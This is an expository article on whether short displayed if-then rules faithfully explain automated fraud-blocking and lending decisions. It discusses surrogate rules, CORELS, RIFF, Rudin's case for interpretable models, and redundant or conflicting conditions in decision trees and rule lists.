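# Transparency of short decision rules for automated high-stakes decisions

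## What a displayed rule is and where it appears in fraud blocking

A displayed rule is a short if-then statement that an automated system shows to people as the reason for one of its decisions. Banks, card processors and online shops use such systems to decide whether a payment goes through while the customer waits. Lenders and courts use related systems for loans and bail. The rule is short so that people can read it. The system itself may be equally simple or may combine hundreds of data points, and the rule is often worded the same way in both cases.

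A customer orders a camera for 620 from a phone she bought last week. Her card payment is blocked, and the case file gives the reason as "new device and amount over 500". A reviewer at the shop or the bank has to decide whether the block should stand. He needs to know which facts triggered the block so that he can check them and judge whether other information, such as a call from the customer to say she has a new phone, should change the outcome. To get her camera, the customer mostly needs to know whether to confirm the payment, go back to her old phone, or pay some other way.

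In practice, the customer may never see the rule. Stripe, a large payment processor, tells merchants to present a payment refused for suspected fraud as a generic decline and to give the customer no further detail. The British building society Nationwide texts cardholders the details of the suspicious payment and asks whether they made it. A reply is enough to lift the block, but the customer doesn't learn what triggered it.

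### From payment to decision

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) describe one working system in unusual detail in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, because they used it to test whether explanations help professional fraud analysts. The system belongs to a large, unnamed online retailer. Their data cover 231,362 payments from late September to late November 2019.

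The process starts with features, which are items of data about a case that a model can use. Some features, such as the amount, come straight from the order. The system computes others from past records. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020), a study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, gives the example of the number of payments on a card in the last hour. "New device" is also a computed feature, and what "new" means depends on how far back the records go. Stripe's *Rules reference* warns merchants that some of its card features count only payments from 2020 onwards. A card that a customer last used with the merchant in 2019 therefore looks the same as one never used there. A rule against large payments from new cards can then block a good customer of many years.

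The underlying model, which is the system that actually produces the decision or score, calculates a risk score from the features. The retailer used a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree puts the payment through a series of yes-or-no tests, and the model combines the trees' results into one number, which the retailer scaled to run from 0 to 1000.

Two thresholds then split the payments into three groups. The system automatically approved payments that scored under 500, which were 82.1 percent of the total, and automatically refused those that scored 617 or more, which were 3.2 percent. The remaining payments, about 14.7 percent by subtraction, fell in the review band, the range of middle scores in which a person decides. The retailer also used its own rules of thumb to send some payments from outside the band to its analysts, and these made up 6.2 percent of the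 payments in the data.

An analyst who opens a case sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the browser and device type, the location of the internet connection, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the payment, reject it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may call the customer. Escalation is much more likely to lead to the right decision, but it takes far more time. Only about 15 percent of the payments in the study were fraudulent, so an analyst who rejected everything that looked suspicious would mostly turn away honest customers.

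Where a payment falls in this split also determines who might read a displayed rule. Nobody asks for a reason when a payment goes through. In the review band, a professional reads the rule and has time to look at other evidence. Above 617, the system refuses the payment automatically, and an employee reads the reason only if the customer complains.

Other companies use different thresholds. Stripe's fraud product, Radar, scores each payment from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the default setting treats scores of 65 and above as elevated risk and 75 and above as high risk. Radar blocks high-risk payments by default and allows elevated-risk ones, which merchants on some plans can send to a review queue. Unlike the retailer, Stripe charges the customer before the merchant reviews the payment. The blocking threshold is no longer a single fixed number. According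 to *Risk setting and risk controls*, Stripe steers merchants towards controls that use machine learning tailored to each business, so the same score could lead to a block at one shop and a sale at another.

Alert systems routinely select some payments for manual review at random, rather than by score, to discover kinds of fraud that the model has not yet learned to detect (*FAA Framework*, 2025). An analyst's first question is why a payment is under review, and for a randomly selected payment, a rule about devices and amounts would be the wrong answer.

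### Conditions, rules, rule sets and rule lists

A condition is a test on one feature, such as "amount over 500". A rule joins one or more conditions with "and" and attaches an outcome, as in "if the device is new and the amount is over 500, block". Researchers call the number of conditions the rule's width (*Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, 2026), so this example has a width of two.

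One rule is seldom enough to run a payment system, and there are two standard ways to combine several. A rule set, also called a decision set, is an unordered collection. In the simplest version, used in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024), every rule has the same outcome. The answer is yes (block) if at least one rule applies and no otherwise, so each rule can be read by itself. If a set contains rules with different outcomes, two conflicting rules can apply to the same payment, and the system needs a way to resolve the conflict. It also needs a default for payments that no rule covers. The definition in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) includes both.

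A rule list is ordered, and the first rule that applies decides the outcome. This prevents ties but makes every rule after the first harder to read, because each has the unstated condition that no earlier rule applied.

Stripe's Radar first checks rules that allow a payment, then rules that block it, then rules that send it to review, but it does not order the rules within each group. Stripe gives the example of a merchant with one rule that blocks all payments over 1,000 dollars and another that allows payments made within the United States at normal risk. A domestic payment of 1,500 dollars at normal risk goes through because Radar checks the allow rule first, but anyone who had seen only the blocking rule would have expected the payment to be blocked.

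Siala and colleagues also note that a decision tree is a set of rules, since each path from top to bottom is a rule and every case follows exactly one path. A random forest is therefore a very large collection of rules, and one rule from each tree applies to any given case. The retailer's model contains perhaps thousands of if-then rules, but no single rule determines the outcome. Extracting the rule "new device and amount over 500" would accurately describe part of one tree but poorly explain the score.

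### Three relations between the rule and the decision

The line in the camera buyer's file can relate to the block in three ways. To tell them apart, we can ask what would have happened if she had spent 490 using the same phone.

**The model consists only of rules.** Many financial institutions still rely on rules as their only defence against fraud, according to *RIFF* (Martins, Bravo and colleagues, 2024), another study with authors from Feedzai. Such systems typically hold tens to hundreds of short rules, each aimed at one pattern of fraud. The displayed rule is the one that triggered the block, and no hidden score contributed to the decision. If the camera were priced at 490, the purchase would go through unless another rule blocked it.

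**The rule is one part of a larger system.** Aparício and colleagues describe this arrangement as the modern one. A machine-learning model scores the payment, and then a layer of rules, mostly written by experts, uses the score and the features to accept the payment, decline it or send it to an analyst. Rules that apply to the same payment can contradict each other, so each has a priority, and the rule with the highest priority determines the outcome. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes the same sequence in retail banking, where an alert goes to the customer and fraud specialists take over if the customer does not respond.

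A short rule in this layer can depend on a complex model. One of the built-in rules in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*, which the company now marks as deprecated, blocks a payment if its risk level is "highest", and that level comes from a model that uses hundreds of factors. Merchants can also combine the risk level with a simple condition, for example by asking for extra authentication when the risk level is above normal and the amount is over 25 dollars. Suppose the rule that stopped the camera purchase had three conditions (new device, amount over 500, elevated risk) and the screen showed only the first two. At 490 this rule would not apply, though the score might trigger a different one. Another customer with a new phone and a 620 camera might get through if their risk was not elevated, which would confuse a reviewer who compared the two files.

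A payment can meet all of a blocking rule's conditions and still not be blocked. Stripe lets merchants test their own rules on a fraction of the payments that meet the conditions. If that fraction is set to 5 percent, the rule is not applied to 95 of every 100 matching payments, and the conditions alone do not explain why it was applied to a particular customer's payment.

**The rule is a surrogate.** A surrogate rule is fitted to imitate the outputs of a different, underlying model. Its makers run the underlying model on many payments, record which ones it blocks, and look for a short rule that picks out roughly the same ones. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), treats this as the usual meaning of "explanation" in machine learning, a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the behaviour of the first. The surrogate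 has no part in the decision, so the system would block the same payments if the company deleted it. The underlying model determines what would have happened at 490, and the rule offers at best a guess.

Some designs tie the rule to the model even more loosely. *Using Computational Approaches to Improve Risk-Stratified Patient Management* proposes a health care system in which one model predicts which patients are at high risk and a separate set of rules supplies the reasons that clinicians see. Those rules come from historical patient data, not from the predicting model. Such a rule may be good medical knowledge, but it is a weaker account of why the model flagged a given patient than a surrogate, which was at least fitted to the model's outputs.

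### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate rule gives the same output as the underlying model. An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons the model actually used, so a surrogate rule can have high fidelity without being a faithful explanation.

Suppose the model blocks payments because of many recent attempts on the card and a delivery address far from the cardholder's home, and doesn't use the device or the amount. Suppose also that thieves with stolen card numbers tend to use unfamiliar devices and buy expensive things. The surrogate rule "new device and amount over 500" could then agree with the model on 970 payments out of 1,000, a fidelity of 97 percent, and still give the wrong reasons every time. Rudin points out that an explanation can perform almost identically to the original model while using completely different features. The reviewer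 in the camera case could spend ten minutes confirming that the phone belongs to the customer without checking anything that went into the score.

The reader usually cannot tell which relation holds from the sentence itself, because its wording is the same in all three, but the information around it can help. In the records that Stripe keeps for merchants, a payment blocked by a merchant's own rule carries the reason "rule", and one blocked by the default rule on the model's score carries a different value, so a reviewer who knows where to look can separate these two. Even then, which rule is recorded may depend partly on timing. When a payment matches two blocking rules, the one that needs data from the card issuer runs later, and Stripe notes that this can affect which rule the block is attributed to. For blocks that come from the score, Stripe's *Risk insights* describes a page that shows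 the merchant some of the model's risk factors, with a button for more. Other systems make fewer distinctions. *Understanding Decline Reasons Related to Fraud Management Services*, from the debit network SHAZAM, lists a single "suspected fraud" code both for payments that met the criteria of a rule and for payments that SHAZAM's fraud service flagged as risky.

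## How short rules are learned from a few features, and what they miss

Experts write many fraud rules by hand. An algorithm can also learn a rule like "new device and amount over 500" from past payments if each payment is labeled as fraudulent or not.

The labels are less reliable than they look. Many arrive late, when a cardholder disputes a charge. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, a study of payments at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, point out that a wrongly blocked payment never gets a reliable label, because nobody sees how it would have turned out. Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues (2021), in *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model*, add that unnoticed frauds stay in the data labelled as honest payments.

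The learner first turns each feature into candidate conditions, which for an amount requires cut-offs. *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift* (Pande and Zeng, 2026) takes its cut-offs from quantiles, the values that a given share of the training cases fall below. So the 500 in the camera buyer's rule may be there only because it was a candidate cut-off, and payments of 490 and 510 may not differ much in risk.

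Then the learner counts how many past payments match each possible rule and how many of those were frauds. Suppose 1,000 past payments include 40 frauds. Of the 100 payments that came from new devices, 25 were frauds. Of those 100, 20 were also for more than 500, and 18 of those 20 were frauds. Adding the second condition raises the share of frauds among the matching payments from 25 to 90 percent, but the rule now catches 18 frauds instead of 25, and adding a condition can never increase that number.

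Most tree learners make these choices greedily. CART, the standard algorithm from 1984, picks the condition that best separates the two outcomes, splits the data, and repeats this in each part without reconsidering earlier splits. Rudin complains that greedy methods can end up with 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy.

### What CORELS minimises

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, replace the greedy search with an exact one. Their algorithm, CORELS, looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

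R = error + λK

where the error is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules (leaving out the default at the end), and λ is a penalty that the user sets. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error by more than one percentage point to improve the score.

CORELS builds lists one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it adds the mistakes made so far to the penalty so far. Adding more rules can't bring the list's score below that sum, so if a known list already does as well, the algorithm discards the unfinished one and all its extensions. Once every list has been checked or discarded, the best one found is provably optimal for the given training data, λ and candidate rules. On records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules that predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts.

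The penalty can remove a useful rule. In the earlier example of 1,000 payments, a second candidate rule, "more than five attempts on the card in the last hour", matches eight payments that the first rule doesn't cover, and seven of them are frauds.

| Rule list | Frauds missed | Honest payments blocked | Error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, approve everything | 40 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.040 |
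| New device and amount over 500 | 22 | 2 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| The same, then more than five attempts | 15 | 3 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.038 |

CORELS keeps the one-rule list and drops the condition on attempts, although that condition was right seven times out of eight. A reviewer who saw only the remaining rule might conclude that repeated attempts don't matter. CORELS would have dropped the condition even if all eight payments had been fraudulent. Angelino and colleagues prove that an optimal list never contains a rule that captures less than a share λ of the data, and eight payments are only 0.8 percent, which is below that threshold.

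### Why rare fraud changes the problem

Fraud made up 4 percent of that example, but it is often rarer. It makes up about 1 percent of BAF, a public synthetic dataset of bank account applications. With λ at 0.01, approving every application in BAF scores 0.010. A single rule that caught every fraud and flagged nobody else would also score 0.010, all of it from the penalty, so any rule that makes even one mistake scores worse than having no rule.

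A smaller λ helps only up to a point. In one public set of 284,807 card payments, 0.17 percent are fraudulent. At λ = 0.001, the first rule has to remove almost 60 percent of all the errors to outweigh its penalty.

CORELS also makes each rule predict the most common outcome among its cases. If 30 percent of the applications in some group are frauds, against 1 percent overall, a bank would want to look at that group, but the rule for it would predict "honest". Counting a missed fraud as worse than a false alarm would ease both problems. Angelino and colleagues mention that CORELS could weight the two outcomes differently, but they do not do this, and their tests are on re-arrest and police stops.

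Overall accuracy is a poor measure of fraud detection. As Nesvijevskaia and colleagues illustrate, if 3 percent of transactions are frauds, a model that flags nothing is 97 percent accurate. Fraud teams commonly look at recall, the share of frauds the system catches, while limiting the false positive rate, the share of honest cases it flags. Martins and colleagues put the usual limit on that rate at under 2 percent.

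Within that limit, a system can still flag many honest applicants. If 1,000 of 100,000 account applications are fraudulent, a false positive rate of 1 percent means 990 honest applicants are flagged, and a rate of 5 percent means 4,950. If the system catches 250 frauds at the 1 percent rate, about four out of five flagged applicants are honest. The model therefore needs to be good at picking out the small fraction of cases with the highest risk, and a rule that looks good on average may do badly at this.

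### RIFF, step by step

Martins and colleagues designed RIFF around this limit. It first generates candidate rules, then selects among them. *On Finding Bi-objective Pareto-optimal Fraud Prevention Rule Sets for Fintech Applications* (2023) describes this two-stage approach as usual in large financial technology firms.

1. The researchers draw two samples from the training data, adjusting both so that 30 percent of the cases are frauds.
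2. On the first sample they train a tree model with 10 to 50 splits. Each path from the top of a tree to one of its end points becomes a candidate rule that predicts fraud.
3. On the second sample, RIFF picks the candidate with the highest share of frauds among the cases it matches. It then removes those cases and ranks the remaining candidates on what is left, so a rule that only repeats an earlier one gets no credit.
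4. RIFF goes on adding rules until the set as a whole flags more than 1 percent of the honest cases.

The last rule usually takes the set over the limit. To compare sets at exactly 1 percent, the researchers apply that rule to a random share of the cases it matches. If the earlier rules flag 0.8 percent of honest cases and the last one would raise the total to 1.3 percent, they apply it to 40 percent of its matches.

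The second sample is needed because the rule that scores best among many candidates usually does so partly by chance. Pande and Zeng measured this effect using simulated data. They set a minimum precision (here, the share of flagged cases that are frauds) or a minimum recall, and chose the combination of up to four rules that performed best on 1,500 validation cases. On fresh data, an average of 20.6 percent of the chosen combinations fell below the minimum. With 150,000 validation cases, the average was 4.5 percent.

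Martins and colleagues tested RIFF on BAF, on 3.5 million real transactions from an undisclosed source, and on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, where the task was to predict default. The strong baseline was LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. FIGS adds up the outputs of only a handful of trees, and FIGU, the researchers' variant of FIGS, reduces overlap between rules from different trees. The table gives recall in percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent, with the average number of rules in brackets.

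| Model | Account fraud (BAF) | Transaction fraud | Card default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 25.2 | 53.1 | 8.4 |
| Rules tuned by experts | – | 15.8 (13) | – |
| CART | 16.0 | 31.5 | 6.3 |
| CART + RIFF | 18.4 (10.4) | 36.2 (17.8) | 13.9 (5.2) |
| FIGS | 21.0 | 39.4 | 6.7 |
| FIGU + RIFF | 15.5 (3.6) | 38.2 (3.4) | 10.4 (1.0) |

On the real transactions, three or four learned rules caught more than twice as much fraud as 13 rules tuned by experts. The best RIFF rule set caught just over a quarter fewer frauds than LightGBM on both fraud datasets. The rules beat LightGBM only on the card default dataset, which is small and has 22 percent positive cases.

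A short list can still contain long rules. Martins and colleagues concede that RIFF can return long, complicated rules, because a path through a tree may contain many tests. Someone who wants to display "new device and amount over 500" may still have to cut conditions from what RIFF produces.

### Rudin's case for using the simple model

If a short rule set could match LightGBM, a company could let the rules decide, and the displayed rule would be the actual reason for the block. Rudin recommends this for high-stakes decisions. She calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms run on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 percent. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding errors in the data and processing it again. She also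 reports that in a 2018 credit-scoring challenge run by the company FICO, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes, and a readable model she built with colleagues won a prize.

Rudin's more general argument is about what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models whose accuracy is close to the best achievable. Many models that work in quite different ways often fit a finite dataset about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple models. Rudin presents this as a theory and says the simple models may be hard to find.

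She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She also accepts interpretable models that are too long to fit on a page. For example, a lender could use hundreds of rules, each sufficient to refuse a loan, and show the applicant only the one that applied.

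For fraud, the argument depends on how "the same level of performance" is measured. Approving every BAF application is about 99% accurate, so by plain accuracy the Rashomon set certainly contains a simple model, but that model catches no fraud. The argument has to be about models with similar recall at a low false positive rate, and there is no guarantee that a short rule set is among them. RIFF's results suggest that none was on two fraud datasets, although a greedy search may have missed a better set. An exact search like that of CORELS, with RIFF's limit on false positives, would be a fairer test.

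### What recent comparisons show

Pande and Zeng, who work at the identity-verification company Socure, tried short rules on BAF in 2026 with a much looser limit, a false positive rate of 5 percent. Their CART tree produced only five usable rules. The combinations they selected caught between 0.77 and 0.91 percent of the fraud and flagged under 0.02 percent of honest applicants, far below the 5 percent allowed. RIFF reached 18.4 percent recall on the same dataset at a stricter limit. Part of the difference probably comes from RIFF's enriched samples, since it is hard for a tree trained on data with 1 percent fraud to isolate groups that are mostly fraud. The result is better evidence about that way of generating rules than about short rules in general.

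Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, come closer to showing where information is lost. They fitted an equation that multiplies features together, simplified it in stages, and tested every stage as a classifier. They scored each stage by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random flagging gets a score equal to the fraud rate, which is about 0.002 for the 284,807 card payments.

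The full equation, with 30 features, scored 0.677. Cutting it to three features barely lowered the score, to 0.675. Keeping only the direction of each feature's effect, as in "high" or "low", gave 0.621. But turning each feature into a yes-or-no condition and adding up points gave only 0.018.

The collapse exaggerates the problem. Lumadjeng and colleagues deliberately put most cut-offs at the median, which about half of all payments exceed, so these cut-offs are very poorly suited to isolating one payment in 600. The features in this dataset are also anonymised mixtures of the original data, so three of them may hold information from many sources. Still, on an online-shopping dataset with named features, such as how many accounts share a device, the score fell from 0.647 for the full equation to 0.639 with directions only and 0.333 with conditions and points. Much of what a short rule misses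 seems to lie in the exact values; for example, "amount over 500" treats purchases of 620 and 6,000 alike.

The directional version keeps most of the accuracy but gives the reader less to check. A rule that predicts fraud when a device's "shared count is high" has no threshold, so a reviewer can't tell whether a particular payment meets it.

Longer rules recover some of the loss. In *ExMo*, Mainali, Psychoula and Petitcolas (2022) learned lists of 125 rules on a dataset of online payments and measured how often a random fraud scores higher than a random honest payment. The result was 0.82 with at most five features per rule and 0.89 with at most nine, compared with 0.93 for XGBoost, another boosted-tree model. However, few reviewers would consider nine conditions a short reason for a decision. These figures cover all thresholds, so the gap at a low false positive rate could be larger or smaller.

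Complexity alone doesn't guarantee better detection, which is partly Rudin's point. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), analysts look only at the riskiest 1 percent of transactions. Under that limit, logistic regression, a weighted sum of features, caught 10.4 percent of the laundering, while a random forest caught 8.0 percent and LightGBM, another tree model, caught 13.9 percent. On card payments, *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) finds that tree models clearly outperform linear ones.

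Results for rules are similar outside fraud. Across the 30 datasets in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026), the best rule learner reached 83.2 percent accuracy but trailed the large tree ensembles by a significant margin, and many modern rule learners did little or no better than CART. Extracting rules from a strong model seems to work better than building a small model from scratch. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), sets of 5 to 30 rules taken from boosted trees consistently beat compact tree models trained directly on the data.

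The models that short rules compete with have since improved. TabPFN-3 is a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data. One comparison in *TabPFN-3* (2026) uses Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, and gives it 1638 against 1309 for a tuned XGBoost. On the usual Elo scale, it would win almost nine times out of ten. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a broad advantage for such models in predicting loan default. Neither result concerns fraud at a low false positive rate, and none of these studies compares short rules with the new models under that limit. The RIFF figures remain the most direct evidence, but their baseline is no longer the strongest available.

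Rudin would object to all such comparisons on a fixed dataset, because people can correct a model they can read. The objection has some force in fraud detection, where patterns change and experts edit rules by hand. But models other than readable rules can also cope with new patterns. During a burst of 206 frauds in the Coinbase data, a general-purpose language model that read each user's recent payments, but had seen no labelled examples of the attack, had a recall 38.4 percentage points higher than a boosted-tree model trained before the attack.

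### When the complex model stays

At the fraud rate in the RIFF study's transaction data, 100,000 payments would include about 7,000 frauds. LightGBM would catch roughly 3,700 of them and the set of three or four rules roughly 2,700, with each flagging 930 honest payments. A company that switched to the rules would therefore miss about a thousand more frauds in exchange for a readable model. Most companies would keep LightGBM, and Rudin's stricter proposal would allow this because the simple model performs worse.

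The people who handle the blocked payments still need a reason, though. According to Nesvijevskaia and colleagues, accuracy matters most when the system raises an alert, but the investigator who takes over needs explicit arguments to confirm or release it. Companies usually compromise by letting the complex model decide and attaching a surrogate rule afterwards. They can make that rule as short as they like without losing any detection.

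Short rules can also play a small part in the decision itself. In Tan and colleagues' system, a language model rates each payment's risk from 1 to 5, and the system normally blocks payments rated 4 or 5. Learned rules, each with a condition on the amount and one or two other conditions, can block a payment rated 3, and a separate condition can release one rated 4. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, these corrections raised recall by 7.3 percentage points, while the share of payments blocked rose only from 5.97 to 6.08 percent. But the system blocks payments rated 5 without using a rule, so a short reason on the reviewer's screen has to come from another source.

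## When the rule is the model: why its explanations can still mislead

A surrogate rule can give the wrong reasons for a decision because a different model makes it. A company avoids that risk if it uses readable rules to make the decision, as Rudin advises. The rule on the screen is then part of the system that blocked the payment, but it can still mislead the customer about what happened.

Suppose a bank decides on payments with this small tree:

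- Amount over 500
  - New device: block
  - Known device: allow
- Amount 500 or less
  - New device: block
  - Known device, third payment in ten minutes: block
  - Known device, any other payment: allow

The block on third payments is there because thieves often try out a stolen card with several small purchases.

The camera buyer tries to pay 620 from the phone she bought last week. The bank blocks the payment and shows her its path through the tree, "amount over 500 and new device", as the reason. Both conditions are true of her payment, and the tree tested both. She will probably conclude that a payment for a cheaper camera would have gone through, but the tree blocks every payment from a new device. A large amount never causes a block in this tree, and it sometimes prevents one. She might go back to her old phone and, still worried about the amount, split the 620 into three payments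 of about 207. If she makes them within ten minutes, the tree blocks the third, although a single payment of 620 from the old phone would have gone through.

### What counts as a sufficient reason

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Write f for the model, v for the case at hand and S for a set of features. S is a sufficient reason for the decision f(v) if

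for every possible case x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

A set of features S is sufficient if the decision stays the same whenever those features keep the values they had in this case, whatever values the other features take. If S is sufficient but removing any one of its features would make it insufficient, it is called an abductive explanation. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, argue that people who ask why a model made a decision should get this kind of explanation, because it is correct for every possible case and includes no unnecessary features.

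In the camera buyer's case, the tree blocks any payment from a new device, whether or not the amount is above the limit and whether or not it is the third payment in ten minutes. The new device alone is therefore a sufficient reason, and the condition "amount over 500" in the rule she saw is redundant. The amount alone is not a sufficient reason, since a payment of 620 from a known device goes through.

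A full path through a tree is always sufficient, because every case that meets all its conditions reaches the same leaf. But the path is often longer than necessary.

| Path through the tree | Decision | What is already sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500, new device | Block | New device |
| Over 500, known device | Allow | Over 500, known device |
| 500 or less, new device | Block | New device |
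| 500 or less, known device, third payment | Block | 500 or less, third payment |
| 500 or less, known device, not third payment | Allow | Known device, not third payment |

Four of the five paths contain a redundant condition. The fourth is the oddest because it lists "known device" among the reasons for a block, as if using a familiar phone had counted against the customer.

If the bank tested the device first, all the decisions would stay the same, and every payment from a new device would get the one-condition reason "new device". But a blocked third payment from a known device would still get "known device, 500 or less, third payment". No order of tests can remove every redundant condition from this tree, because a small third payment from a new device meets two sufficient reasons for a block but can follow only one path. The other path needs an extra condition to exclude it.

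*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that only a very restricted class of decision policies can be drawn as a tree without redundant conditions in its paths. It also proves that in some trees a path tests every feature although one of them settles the decision. Trees built to be as small as possible have the same fault. In an optimal tree by Hu, Rudin and Seltzer for judging games of tic-tac-toe, one path has five conditions, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show that two of them are enough. In a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, they found a path of 19 conditions, at least ten of which were redundant.

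### Conflicting rules and the default

A rule set can also contain conflicting rules. Suppose one rule blocks payments over 500 from new devices, while another allows any payment to a shop where the customer has bought before. If the camera buyer is a regular at the shop, both rules apply to her. The system's method for resolving the conflict then decides her case, but the line on the screen, "New device and amount over 500", omits it. Those conditions are not a sufficient reason for the block, since another customer can meet both and still have the payment approved.

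Siala and colleagues prove when a reader can trust a rule as it stands. If a rule conflicts with no other rule, its conditions are a sufficient reason for the decision in every case it applies to. If no other rules in the set conflict with each other either, and the rule has no redundant conditions, none of its conditions can be dropped. The proof covers conditions that fix a feature at one value, such as "the device is new". Where these requirements fail, finding a sufficient reason with no unnecessary conditions can be computationally hard, and a reviewer will not find one just by looking at the rules.

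Testing rules on past data does not rule out conflicts between them. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that one well-known method for learning rule sets checks for overlaps only among the cases in its dataset, so two rules that never applied to the same payment in the past may both apply to a future one.

When no rule applies and the default decides, there are no matched conditions to show, so a full explanation has to give a failed condition for every rule. For example, a system might block a payment if the device is new and the amount is over 500, or if there were more than five attempts on the card in the last hour. A payment from a known device after one attempt goes through because the device is known and there were few attempts. With 100 rules, explaining a default decision this way can take up to 100 conditions.

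This matters little in fraud blocking, where the default is usually to approve. But a lender might approve only applicants who meet one of its approval rules and refuse everyone else by default. "No rule applied" is then a true explanation for every refusal, but it gives the applicant nothing to act on.

### Late rules in a list

Rule lists avoid conflicts, but each rule carries the unstated condition that no earlier rule applied. Here is a list for the same bank:

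1. If the customer has confirmed the payment in the bank's app, allow it.
2. Otherwise, if the device is new and the amount is over 500, block it.
3. Otherwise, if the customer has bought from this shop before, allow it.
4. Otherwise, if the amount is over 500, block it.
5. Otherwise, allow it.

The camera buyer has not confirmed the payment and has never bought from the shop. Rule 2 blocks her, and the explanation she sees is "new device and amount over 500". It omits the condition most useful to her, that she hadn't confirmed the payment, because that condition belongs to rule 1. Later rules matter too, because if she goes back to her old phone, rule 2 no longer applies but rule 4 still blocks her. "Not confirmed, amount over 500, new to this shop" is therefore a sufficient reason for the block, and it doesn't mention the device.

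Marques-Silva and Ignatiev work through abstract lists with the same properties. In one, the deciding rule has three conditions, but one is superfluous, and the true reason needs another condition that appears only in the rule above. Someone who copied out the deciding rule would therefore include the superfluous condition and miss the one from the rule above.

They describe a method that a person could follow by hand, which is to list the conditions of the rule that applied, then add one failed condition from each earlier rule with a different outcome. The resulting conditions always guarantee the outcome, but often include unnecessary ones. They tried a similar method on lists learned by CN2, an algorithm from 1989, and used a program to remove redundant conditions. On the worst dataset, about half the conditions in an average explanation were redundant. For paths through decision trees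 from the company Interpretable AI, the worst figure was about 60 percent.

The customer's own question, whether some change would reverse the decision, is harder still. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that it is NP-complete for rule lists, so no known method can answer it quickly for every long list. That result concerns the worst case, however. Their software checked an explanation for redundancy in a small fraction of a second, so a bank could compute good reasons even though a person could not. List length also matters, since a reader of the three-rule list that CORELS found for re-arrest has at most two earlier rules to keep in mind.

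### How common the faults are

Siala and colleagues measured these faults in models that ordinary software produces. They used public datasets from the UCI repository, each with at least 100 cases. They trained classification trees with scikit-learn, a free library that builds trees greedily, and with Interpretable AI, which searches for optimal trees. They also trained rule sets with Orange, a data-mining toolkit. They tuned settings such as maximum rule length in all three and held back a fifth of each dataset for testing.

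They then removed duplicate rules and rules that could never apply, and ran a SAT solver on the rest. A SAT solver is a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. To test "amount over 500" in the rule "amount over 500 and new device", the solver would look for a payment of 500 or less that comes from a new device and that no other rule would block. If there is none, the condition is redundant. Siala and colleagues call this global redundancy because it depends on the other rules. A condition is locally redundant if it follows from the rest of its own rule. For example, "over 200" is locally redundant in a rule that also requires "over 500". They limited the analysis of each model to one hour.

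| Software | Models | Timed out | Models with a globally redundant condition | Average share of conditions redundant in those models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn trees | 196 | 21 | 175 | 33% |
| Interpretable AI trees | 177 | 0 | 135 | 10% |
| Orange rule sets | 127 | 12 | 13 | about 0% |

For scikit-learn, 175 and 21 add up to 196, so every tree the solver finished appears to have had at least one globally redundant condition. The optimal trees did better, but many still had such conditions.

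Part of the scikit-learn figure probably comes from how the library splits cases. It often divides a group in two because one half is a little purer than the other, even though both halves get the same answer. The final condition on each of those paths is then redundant. A bank that used the tree for risk scores would have a reason to keep the split, since the two halves would get different scores. Siala and colleagues found almost no global redundancy in trees that predict numbers, because two paths rarely give exactly the same number. But once a bank blocks everything above a threshold, many different scores lead to the same decision, so conditions that affect only the score become redundant again.

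The Orange rule sets had the opposite fault. Their rules contained almost nothing superfluous, but about half the pairs of rules with different outcomes could apply to the same case. A set had 175 rules on average, so if these divided evenly between two outcomes, about 3,800 pairs could conflict. The researchers also found conflicts among the rules from Anchors, a tool that explains other models.

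That number overstates the problem in daily use. The solver counts a conflict if any possible case meets both rules, even if no such customer ever appears. It excludes impossible combinations, such as an amount both over 500 and under 200, but does not account for how common the others are. A count of real payments on which two rules disagreed would be more useful to a bank, but the study does not give one.

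### Short rules, long model

The longest rule in an Orange set had about three conditions on average, so any single rule would have been easy to read. But the whole set had about 405 conditions, so someone shown one rule would have seen less than one percent of them.

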